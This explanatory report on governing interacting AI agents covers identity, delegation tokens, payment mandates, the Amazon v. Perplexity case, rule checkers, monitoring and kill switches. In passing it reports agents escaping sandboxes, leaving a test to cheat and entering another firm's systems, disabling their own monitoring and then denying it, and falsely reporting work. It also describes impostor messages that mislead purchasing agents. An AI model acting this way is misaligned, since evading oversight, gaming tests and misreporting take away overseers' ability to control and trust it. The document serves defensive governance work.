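A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its valid authority for someone who lacks that authority. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the folder also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

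Language-model agents are especially prone to this because their instructions and their data both arrive as text. Suppose an impostor sends the purchasing agent a message in the supplier's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking customers to update their records. If the agent may edit supplier records, it might make the change. The finance system would find a genuine agent, the right principal and an edit within a valid permission, and the next payment would go to the impostor.

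Hardy's remedy was to attach authority to each request. The user would have to give the compiler permission to write to a particular file, which a user without that permission could not do. The same method can work for a firm's help-desk agent. An agent with access to every customer's file may be persuaded to give somebody's address to a stranger's agent. If it needs a token from the customer concerned to open a file, the database will reject the request without one. The Model Context Protocol contains a related safeguard, which forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other services.

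This remedy helps less with the changed bank details, because the retailer did authorize its agent to edit them. The best protection there is to narrow the agent's permissions. An agent that buys kettles doesn't need to edit bank details, and one that does need to could be required to get a second person's approval. NIST warns that agents running on an employee's own computer often get all of the employee's access, and recommends confining them to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. It adds that even an agent with strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

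### IDs and infrastructure for agents

Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system could have an identifier linked to information that counterparties need, such as who deployed it, what certificates it has and whether it has been involved in incidents. A supplier could look up a purchasing agent before offering credit, much as it would look up a company. They argued that IDs could be warranted where the stakes are high, though not for everything, and that companies that let AI systems make financial transactions could experiment with incentives for using IDs.

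*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats agent identity as part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents themselves. Some of these systems attribute actions to agents and their users. Others shape how agents interact, for instance by giving agent traffic separate channels. The rest detect and remedy harmful actions, such as by rolling back a transaction. The paper compares this infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic and that online shopping depends on.

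*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues (2025), focuses on the link between a person and an agent. It adds three tokens to the login standards that websites already use. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. Because few people can write permissions in code, the paper also suggests translating ordinary instructions into formal access rules that a person can inspect. The user could then catch a mistranslation before the agent acts, but only by reading the rules.

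All three papers offer designs and no trials. NIST has taken up the practical side. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies such basic questions as how to identify an agent within a firm and what information its identity should include. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The August post drew on those comments, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series in October. The August advice comes down to four requirements:

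- Give every agent its own credentials, and never a person's.
- Make those credentials short-lived, and restrict each to a particular service.
- Grant only the access that the task needs, and narrow it at each delegation.
- Ask people for approval sparingly, to avoid approval fatigue.

Companies can meet most of these requirements with existing standards. But the project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes, although later versions may include them. It therefore mainly serves the singular tier, where organisations already have the most control. For example, it gives the retailer good advice about its own purchasing agent but doesn't cover unknown agents that contact its help desk.

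A public registry could help with unfamiliar agents. According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity*, a discussion draft from US Senator Mark Warner suggests that the Federal Trade Commission maintain a register of trusted agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official who wants digital IDs for agents, said in August that federal agencies themselves had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

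### Signed requests and payment mandates

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a line of text that names the program, but anyone can copy that line. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its web crawlers as ordinary browsers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. Signed requests would make such disputes easier to settle.

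The agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own website. For each request, the agent's software uses the matching private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting and a short validity period. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature soon expires and doesn't work on other sites. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is standardising the method. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare checks these signatures for the websites it protects.

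A shop can learn from a valid signature which company operates the agent, but nothing about the customer or the purchase. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the web's new identity layer will show who is making a request but not whether to accept it. This is true of signed requests, which is why payment firms have added mandates.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and American Express. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed records of what the customer has authorised. When the customer is present, the shop signs a cart listing the exact goods and price, and the customer signs it too. When the customer is away, the agent relies on an intent mandate signed beforehand, such as permission to buy one kettle for at most £40 before Friday. Another mandate goes to the card network and the bank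 so they can see that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

This closes a gap in the kettle order, where the payment service couldn't verify that any person had confirmed the purchase. A signed cart is evidence that somebody with the customer's key confirmed it. An intent mandate is weaker, because a malicious web page could still cause the agent to buy a bad kettle for £39. Software can easily check a price against a limit, but judging whether the customer would have wanted the goods is harder.

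The card networks have their own versions. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets shops recognise approved agents by their signatures. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents. The pilots show that the messages get through and that banks will pay. But a few hundred purchases among approved partners can't show how well the system resists fraud, because hardly any criminals had a chance to attack it.

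### Amazon v. Perplexity

The cases discussed so far required only the principal's permission. When an agent uses an online shop, the customer decides what it may do with their account, but the shop also decides who may use its site. *Amazon v. Perplexity* arose because customers had allowed Perplexity's agent to use their accounts and Amazon had not allowed it on its site.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an Assistant that can browse and buy on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts at the users' direction, but did not disclose that it was an AI agent and violated Amazon's terms of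 service. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which the appeals court held that users' permission was no longer enough for a company that kept entering their Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. On the same reasoning, Amazon's refusal overrode its customers' consent. The appeals court suspended Chesney's order while it considered the case.

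On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Users had accessed them through their own computers with the help of the Assistant, which the court called "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court did not rule that a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary agent users to criminal liability.

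Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's users can therefore keep shopping on Amazon through the Assistant. The suit goes back to the district court, and no court has given a final judgment.

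The ruling treats the user as the one who acts, but leaves open whether the user has the right to use an agent. Nobody can delegate a permission they don't hold, so if Amazon's terms require customers to do their shopping themselves, a customer may have no permission to give an agent. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could enforce those terms by closing accounts, but few retailers want to penalize their own customers.

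The court also limited its decision to "access" under the hacking laws and to the facts before it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how the makers of agents help their users, and to treat a maker as the actor once that help passes a point nobody has yet defined. The Assistant worked through the user's own computer, so the court's reasoning applies less well to an agent that runs on its developer's servers and shops while its user is asleep.

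### Anonymity, gatekeepers and agents that never register

The case also shows why an agent's operator might prefer not to identify it, since a shop that recognises an agent can turn it away. Users have privacy reasons too. Flanagan worries that reliable IDs would let companies connect what a person's agents do on different sites. An agent's instructions can also reveal more than a browsing history. Instead of learning only that somebody looked at its flights, an airline could learn that the person needs a cheap flight that suits a certain medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview, and that they want to keep the trip from their current employer.

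Designers can reduce this risk. A signed request identifies the operator but doesn't have to identify the user. An issuer can also give the same user a different number at every service, as some login systems already do, so that two shops can't use that number to match their records. The issuer still knows which numbers belong to the same user and could disclose this to a court. However, this concentrates knowledge about users in the issuer, particularly if services check each token with it. A shop that delivers a purchase also still learns a name and address. Anonymity matters most when an agent is only reading, and in that case a service has little reason to ask who sent it.

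The objection about gatekeeping is harder to answer. If a handful of companies decide which agents count as trusted, they can exclude rivals or charge for entry, and Amazon has its own shopping agent. Defenders of signed requests reply that anybody can publish a key, so the method needs no central list. But an open standard doesn't oblige a shop to accept an agent whose signature it has verified, and may even make refusal easier. Civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The ruling removed one legal means of stopping unwelcome agents, but shops can still block them by technical means.

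Criminals will not register their agents. The usual reply is that a register only needs to make honest agents recognisable, so that services can give them faster access and tightly limit everyone else. This works well at an interface built for software, where every caller is a program, but badly on an ordinary website, where an agent that uses a person's browser and password looks like that person. Limits on unidentified visitors there would fall mostly on humans. People who run their own agents at home could also be treated as suspicious. A requirement to identify agents is therefore most practical at the point of payment, where a bank already authenticates the customer and can refuse the transaction.

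## Automatic limits, monitoring and shutdown

Once a service knows which agent is calling and for whom, software can apply the right limits before the call takes effect. When a company's agents make 60,000 calls an hour, only software can check every one. Companies can test agents together before deployment, cap what they spend and how often they act, check each action against written rules, monitor for trouble, and halt agents that cause it. The table shows who can operate each mechanism in the three governance tiers.

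| Mechanism | One organisation | Shared framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Deployer, with all its agents | Participants together, if the agreement requires it | Deployer, against simulated strangers |
| Caps | Deployer | Deployer for its own agents, framework operator for shared totals | Deployer for its own agents, each service for its callers |
| Rules checked before an action | Deployer | Deployer for outgoing calls, framework operator for messages on its system | Deployer for outgoing calls |
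| Monitoring | Deployer, with all the logs | Framework operator, if participants share data | Each party, on its own side |
| Halting | Deployer, for every agent | Deployer for its own agents, framework operator for a participant's access | Deployer, for its own agents |

### Joint testing

In a joint test, the agents run together as they will in deployment, but without access to real money or customers. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a small set of actions, then adding more as the results justify it. Testers should also cause failures on purpose, for example by taking a sub-agent offline, corrupting an intermediate result or delaying a reply. The retailer could hold back the payment service's confirmation to see whether the purchasing agent pays twice.

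Such tests can reveal failures that happen often, like those of the nine-agent team that missed sepsis cases. Finding rare failures takes far more runs. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, testers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so testing every pair this thoroughly takes about 13,500 runs, and some faults appear only when three agents interact. The agents and the links between them may also change after the test. Reid and colleagues therefore warn of a wide gap between what current methods evaluate and what happens in use.

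Joint testing also needs the firms' cooperation. Reid and colleagues suggest the shared agreement require it and the framework provide the test environment. A supplier might reasonably hesitate, since a retailer that can run a thousand trial negotiations could learn the lowest price the supplier's sales agent will accept.

### Caps on spending, rate and scope

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can spend, a rate cap limits how many actions it can take in a given period, and a scope cap limits the tools, data and counterparties it can reach. Software can enforce these caps without identifying why an agent is misbehaving. For example, the same limit on orders per hour applies to an agent stuck in a loop and to one under an attacker's control.

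Caps limit damage but don't prevent it. The amounts they allow can also add up, as with the payment sub-agents' tokens, so a retailer that allows ten orders an hour of up to £48,000 each needs a cap on total spending. If it sets that cap for an average week, the agent will reach it and stop buying when orders rise just before Christmas. Reid and colleagues add caps on how many sub-agents may run at once and how long each may run. The time limit keeps a sub-agent from running indefinitely after its coordinator has stopped.

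Voluntary caps work poorly when agents of different firms draw on the same resource, because a firm that restrains its own agents mostly leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared a simulated resource such as a fishery or pasture. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The framework operator therefore has to enforce the limit, through quotas, prices or automatic throttling when total use gets too high. In open environments, a service can limit each caller, but anyone who can start new agents under new names gets a new allowance with each one.

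### One rule set, checked against the kettle order

Some limits need conditions, exceptions and follow-up duties. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose a language for writing these and a program that checks every action against them. "Deontic" refers to the logic of permission and duty. Widely used rule engines only allow or refuse an action. The paper adds duties that follow from a permitted action, waivers of those duties, and a ranking that decides which rule wins when two conflict. In plain words instead of the paper's notation, the retailer's rules might be:

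```
1  MAY       order stock, if price <= £24 each and total <= £48,000
2  MUST NOT  order from a new supplier, if total > £25,000
3  MAY       order from a new supplier, if the finance department
             has signed an approval, price <= £24 each
             and total <= £48,000
4  MUST      book a delivery slot within 1 hour of an order
5  WAIVED    rule 4, if the supplier ships direct to customers

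Rule 3 outranks rule 2, and rule 2 outranks rule 1.
Refuse anything that no rule permits.
```

The purchasing agent now tries to order 2,000 kettles at £23.10 each, or £46,200 in all, from a supplier the retailer has never used.

1. The checking software intercepts the call and reduces it to three facts: who is acting (the purchasing agent), what it is doing (placing an order) and what the action concerns (this order).
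2. The price and total satisfy rule 1. But the supplier is new and the total is above £25,000, so rule 2 applies and outranks rule 1. The software refuses the call and returns the reason.
3. The agent asks the finance department for approval, and a manager there signs one. The software accepts it only because the signature comes from the department that rule 3 names.
4. The agent tries again. Rules 2 and 3 now conflict, rule 3 wins, and the order goes out.
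5. The order creates the duty in rule 4. The software records the deadline, and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. It also logs which rule permitted the order and which version of the rules was in force.

The language model plays no part in deciding whether an order is allowed. If a malicious message leads the agent to attempt a forbidden order, the software still refuses it. The software also refuses an order if the checker crashes or takes too long. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 60,000 orders would take less than ten minutes of computing, whereas 500 people would need an hour to read them.

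Under these five rules, the agent could still avoid needing approval by splitting the purchase into two orders of 1,000 kettles, each costing £23,100. A weekly limit on total spending with each new supplier would catch the split, but the checker would then need a record of past orders, and the prototype is fast partly because it stores only stable rules. The software also cannot make the agent book the delivery slot. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it can issue a duty with certainty but can only track whether the agent fulfils it. Their prototype only simulates signature checks, so it shows that the logic works but not that the system is secure.

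A written threshold also makes it easier to notice when controls are loosened. The paper describes financial firms that gradually relaxed the confirmations an agent needed, until a system they still governed as a cautious pilot had the powers of a high-risk system. If the £25,000 limit is part of the rules, raising it leaves a record and can require approval. This helps less if the manager who wants a higher limit can also edit the rules.

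The same checker can inspect messages to other agents, but it can't impose the retailer's rules on the supplier. A framework operator can reject messages that break common rules, provided the participants interpret the messages the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that even a field labelled "deadline" may mean different things to two firms. The supplier might take 1 March as the day it must ship the kettles, while the retailer takes it as the day they must arrive.

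### Three hundred alarms an hour

A monitor is software, often another language model, that looks for signs of harm that no rule describes. It might notice, for instance, that an agent has read a customer's file and is about to email an outside address. Suppose that 6 of the 60,000 calls in an hour are harmful, and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The alarms in an hour are then

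6 × 0.90 = 5.4 real

59,994 × 0.005 ≈ 300 false

or about 305 in total, of which 5 or 6 are real. Only one alarm in 57 is worth having, even though the monitor is right more than 99% of the time, because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, 25 people must be at work at any moment, and the company needs over a hundred employees to cover the whole week. That is far fewer than the 500 it would take to read every call. But the reviewers would have to dismiss 56 false alarms for each real one, and they would probably dismiss some of the real ones too, much as the users of coding agents approved almost everything put before them.

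The company could instead block every flagged call automatically, which needs no reviewers. However, a harmless task of thirty calls would then have a

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14

chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming that the errors are independent. Of 2,000 tasks an hour, about 280 would stall for no reason. Most firms would respond by making the monitor less sensitive, and it would then miss more of the harmful calls.

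Automatic blocking makes more sense where a wrongful block does little harm compared with a wrongful action. If 0.8% of the company's calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, it makes 480 irreversible calls an hour, and the monitor wrongly flags two or three of them. The software can hold flagged irreversible calls until someone reviews them, and let flagged reversible calls go ahead and be checked later.

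A second monitor could also re-examine the 305 alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and only 5% of the false ones, about 20 are left, a quarter of them real, and two people can handle them. However, the system would miss about one more harmful call every two hours. This calculation assumes the two monitors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. In August 2026, TechSpot reported estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring would use about 20% as much as the models it monitors. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring.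 Reid and colleagues advise developers not to train agents on a monitor's scores, since this could teach them to avoid detection.

The rates of 90% and 0.5% are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own. It could plant actions known to be bad and count how many raise an alarm, adapting a method that Reid and colleagues propose for testing human reviewers. No monitor at one firm, however accurate, will reveal that two suppliers' prices move together. A marketplace can detect that pattern, and Reid and colleagues suggest that it suspend the agents involved.

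### How fast a company can stop its own agents

An alert is of little use without a way to stop the agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox. An alert fired about 12 minutes after its first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

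In November OpenAI announced a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company's *Control Room* says the system is connected to every research job that runs a model. A monitor or a person marks a job for termination. When the job next requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary stored copy, in that permission check, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system works again.

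At 60,000 calls an hour, a company's agents would make about 580 more calls in 35 seconds, compared with 150,000 in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene. In the September case, detection and acknowledgement took 15 minutes, so an instant halt would have saved little more. The new system lets the monitor pause a job without waiting for a person, but an alarm still has to go off first.

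The system also covers only OpenAI's own research, mainly on its most advanced models. It is a good example of control by one organisation, which owns the models, the computers and the list of jobs. If the retailer built something similar, it could stop the purchasing agent and its sub-agents, but the supplier's agent would keep processing the order. If the retailer stopped its agents after the supplier had shipped the kettles but before payment, somebody would have to settle the debt by hand.

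Restarting carries its own risks. In one outage OpenAI described, a circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, the changes all ran at once and took several models partly out of service for about 30 minutes. A retailer that halts its agents for an afternoon should therefore discard or recheck queued orders before letting the agents resume.

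### Limits and halts in financial markets

Stock markets have dealt with fast, competing programs longer than any other field, and their regulators require most of these mechanisms. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 requires American brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches an exchange if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks mistaken. EU rules in force since 2018 also require trading firms to cap the number of messages they send and test their algorithms with the trading venue's systems. Under the EU rules, each firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, and monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds.

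These controls have failed when a firm set a limit but did not enforce it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders that exceeded it.

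Ten years later, a trader's error at Citigroup in London tested both automatic blocks and warnings. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up list of warnings and could dismiss it without reading to the end. A trading algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024.

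Exchanges can also halt trading across the whole market. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the next year that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But its members run the mechanism or trade under it, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. China dropped its own market-wide halt in January 2016 after four days of trading, because the thresholds seemed to make investors rush to sell before trading stopped.

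Halting only part of a market can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares they could not trade. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause on the futures exchange was enough for futures prices to start recovering, but many individual shares kept falling on exchanges that had not paused.

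### Why open networks cannot copy the exchange

An exchange can do all this because every order passes through it. It can identify its members, receives their orders in one format, has a recent price to compare each order with, can stop all trading at the same moment, and can cancel trades afterwards. Members accept these powers in order to trade there. An online marketplace where agents buy and sell could have most of these powers, so the financial model suits federated governance fairly well.

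The kettle order has no such centre if the retailer found the supplier on the open web. A card network or bank comes closest for payments, since it can refuse them, but it knows little about how the agents arrived at them. Model developers have a wider reach. Three companies supply most of the market for agents, and each could refuse to run its model for a particular customer. However, a developer may not know what effects an agent's output has elsewhere, and switching off a whole model would also stop every harmless agent that runs on it. Neither measure would stop agents that run on models anyone can download.

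American proposals for kill switches mostly concern developers. A House bill from July 2026 would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down, while a Senate bill would leave control of the switch with the companies. In September, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models. Stan reports experts' doubts that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to have no single point of failure, and a company may not control all of them. Even a perfect switch would be a poor tool against harm from two pricing agents interacting, since neither is dangerous by itself.

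The Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on cooperation among AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, take a broader approach in a memo based on a workshop of 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, lists its five areas for action:

- Identify: develop standard agent IDs, registries of models and other infrastructure for tracing responsibility.
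- Evaluate: build tests and sandboxes in which agents interact, and look for conflict, collusion and manipulation.
- Monitor: watch continuously, and contain problems automatically at the speed of the agents.
- Report: create ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

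The memo also covers lessons from financial markets. Its call for automatic containment is the hardest of the five to meet outside a single organisation or marketplace, because it requires an operator with power over other people's agents. A registry or a test environment can start with volunteers, but a halt has to be compulsory. The Foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), discussed which organisations are best placed to carry out each action.

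## Incident reports and records of what agents did

Halting an agent stops further harm, but somebody still has to establish which agents caused the harm already done and for whom they were acting, a task known as attribution. If several firms' agents took part, attribution depends on what each firm recorded. Nobody will examine those records unless somebody notices that something went wrong and tells the other firms.

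### What a record must hold

Take the supplier's call to the credit-scoring service in the kettle order. An investigator from outside the supplier needs five things from the supplier's record of it:

- The call: what the agent asked for, what came back and when.
- The agent and its principal: which running copy of which agent made the call, and for which organisation.
- The authority used: who issued the token, to whom and with what limits. The log should leave out the token itself, since anybody who read it there could use it.
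- The inputs relied on: everything the model had in front of it when it made the call, and the model's version.
- A shared identifier: a number that also appears in other firms' records of the same job.

An agent's calls to other systems are easy to record, since web servers have logged calls for decades. Recording the inputs matters more for a language-model agent than for conventional software, whose code shows how it reaches a result. An investigator who wants to know whether a credit score affected an agent's decision can rerun the decision with a different score, but this requires the full input and the same version of the model. The test is no longer possible once the developer withdraws that version.

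Engineers already have a standard for the shared identifier. Trace Context, which the web standards body W3C adopted in 2020, gives each job a 32-character ID that every service includes in the calls it makes. Companies use it mainly to find faults in their own systems, and a firm that receives a call from outside may replace the ID with a new one. In A2A, the retailer and the supplier both know the task ID, but the sales agent is not required to include it when it calls a third firm.

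The record should come from the harness or a gateway, not from the agent's own account. The agents in the AI Village reported, apparently sincerely, on a contact list that never existed. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### A wrong order in three logs

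Suppose the kettle order goes wrong. The retailer gets its 2,000 kettles, but at £23.90 each and paid in advance, when the supplier would normally have charged £23.10 and waited 30 days. The retailer has paid £1,600 too much. These are the relevant entries in the three firms' logs, all invented:

| Time | Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:58 | Retailer | Asked supplier for 2,000 kettles; supplier's task number is T-58 |
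| 10:02:03 | Supplier | Opened T-58; draft price £23.10 |
| 10:02:05 | Supplier | Sent credit query Q-9071 for T-58: "Example Stores", £46,200 |
| 10:02:05 | Scoring service | Q-9071: matched name to company 417; returned score of 31 |
| 10:02:06 | Supplier | Q-9071 returned 31; rule for scores under 50: add 80p, ask for payment in advance |
| 10:02:20 | Retailer | T-58: received quote of £23.90, payment in advance; under £24, so placed order |

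The retailer is company 932. The scoring service instead picked company 417, which trades under the same name and pays its bills late. So the sales agent applied its rule for bad risks, and the purchasing agent accepted the quote because it was under the limit.

None of the firms could have worked this out alone. The retailer's log contains a price but no reason for it. The supplier's log contains a low score that looks like any other. The scoring service answered a query but was never told how the answer was used. An investigator can connect the logs only because the supplier's log contains both the task number it shares with the retailer and the query number it shares with the scoring service.

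If the supplier keeps no log, the retailer doesn't know that anybody asked for a credit score, so it has no reason to approach the scoring service. Even if it guesses correctly and the service agrees to search, the records only partly explain the price. The name and time suggest a match, and the £46,200 in the query is a good clue that the supplier first meant to charge £23.10, but the retailer still can't tell why the supplier added 80p. The supplier might have a rule about bad credit risks, it might have been running out of kettles, or its agent might have inferred that the retailer would pay nearly £24. A shared identifier would confirm that the query belonged to this order, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

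If the scoring service keeps no log instead, the supplier can prove that it received a score of 31, but nobody can tell whether the service confused two companies, used an old file or scored the right company harshly. The retailer would need a different correction in each case. If the retailer keeps no log, the other two firms can explain the price, but they can't show whether the buyer had allowed the agent to pay in advance.

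If a firm's log is missing, the logs of the firms it exchanged messages with can cover those messages, but not what happened inside the firm. The more firms there are in a chain, the more likely it is that at least one lacks a usable log. If five firms each have an independent 90% chance of having kept one, the chance that all five did is about 59%.

A firm might also edit its log once it knows a dispute is coming. To guard against that suspicion, it can deposit a hash of each day's log with a third party. A hash is a short string computed from the log that changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching hash proves that the log has not changed since that day, but not that the firm recorded everything.

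### Two definitions of an incident

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explains. The deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). It starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

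The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a template for reports on 26 September 2025, along with a consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). It planned for the final version to apply from August 2026, but apparently none has followed. The guidance is now less urgent because the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, and Article 73 probably applies to no systems until then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission itself, as Foo (2025) reported in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*.

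The American definition is based on what the agent did. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) A control incident occurs when one or more agents compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The action need not involve hacking or harm anyone outside the organisation. An unauthorised payment counts, for example. The document also covers near-misses, which could foreseeably have become control incidents.

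Several cases show how far apart the two definitions are.

| Case | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer overpays because of another firm's credit score | No. The use is not high-risk and the loss is small | No. Every agent followed its instructions |
| The same confusion costs a sole trader her credit | Possibly, as data protection is a fundamental right | No |
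| A hospital uses the nine-agent team's sepsis program and patients die | Yes, if the program is a high-risk AI system | No. The coders did their assigned work |
| Two suppliers' agents learn to keep prices at £24 | No | No |
| An impostor persuades an agent to change a supplier's bank details | Probably not | No. An attacker directed the action |
| An agent in a test enters a stranger's computers and does no damage | No | Yes |

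The EU definition covers the sepsis program better because a death counts whether or not any agent disobeyed. But the report would be about the finished program and its provider. Unless the provider looked for the cause in the records of how the agents built the program, no one would learn that it was bad because each coder left safety to the others. The American definition is better for the agent that strays into a stranger's computers, which a regulator would surely want to know about before the same agent does damage.

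Neither definition covers the overpriced kettles or the collusive prices. A press release about the practices uses slightly different wording, describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). The buyer did not intend to pay for another company's bad credit, so the kettle order could qualify under that wording if £1,600 is significant. But almost any disappointing outcome is outside the user's intent, and a company that had to log them all would soon stop reading the log. The document's narrower definition is easier to defend if the aim is to find agents that escape control, but it shouldn't serve as the general definition of an AI incident.

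Another proposal avoids both problems by requiring developers to state beforehand what must not happen. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours. The proposal concerns national security, but a marketplace could use the same method. Its members might agree on the claim that no buyer pays more because of somebody else's credit record. The kettle order would then be an incident even though no agent disobeyed. However, this approach catches only failures of claims that somebody thought to write down.

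### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a September article from the International Bar Association. According to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI announced the incident publicly and also told the EU's AI Office. They argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

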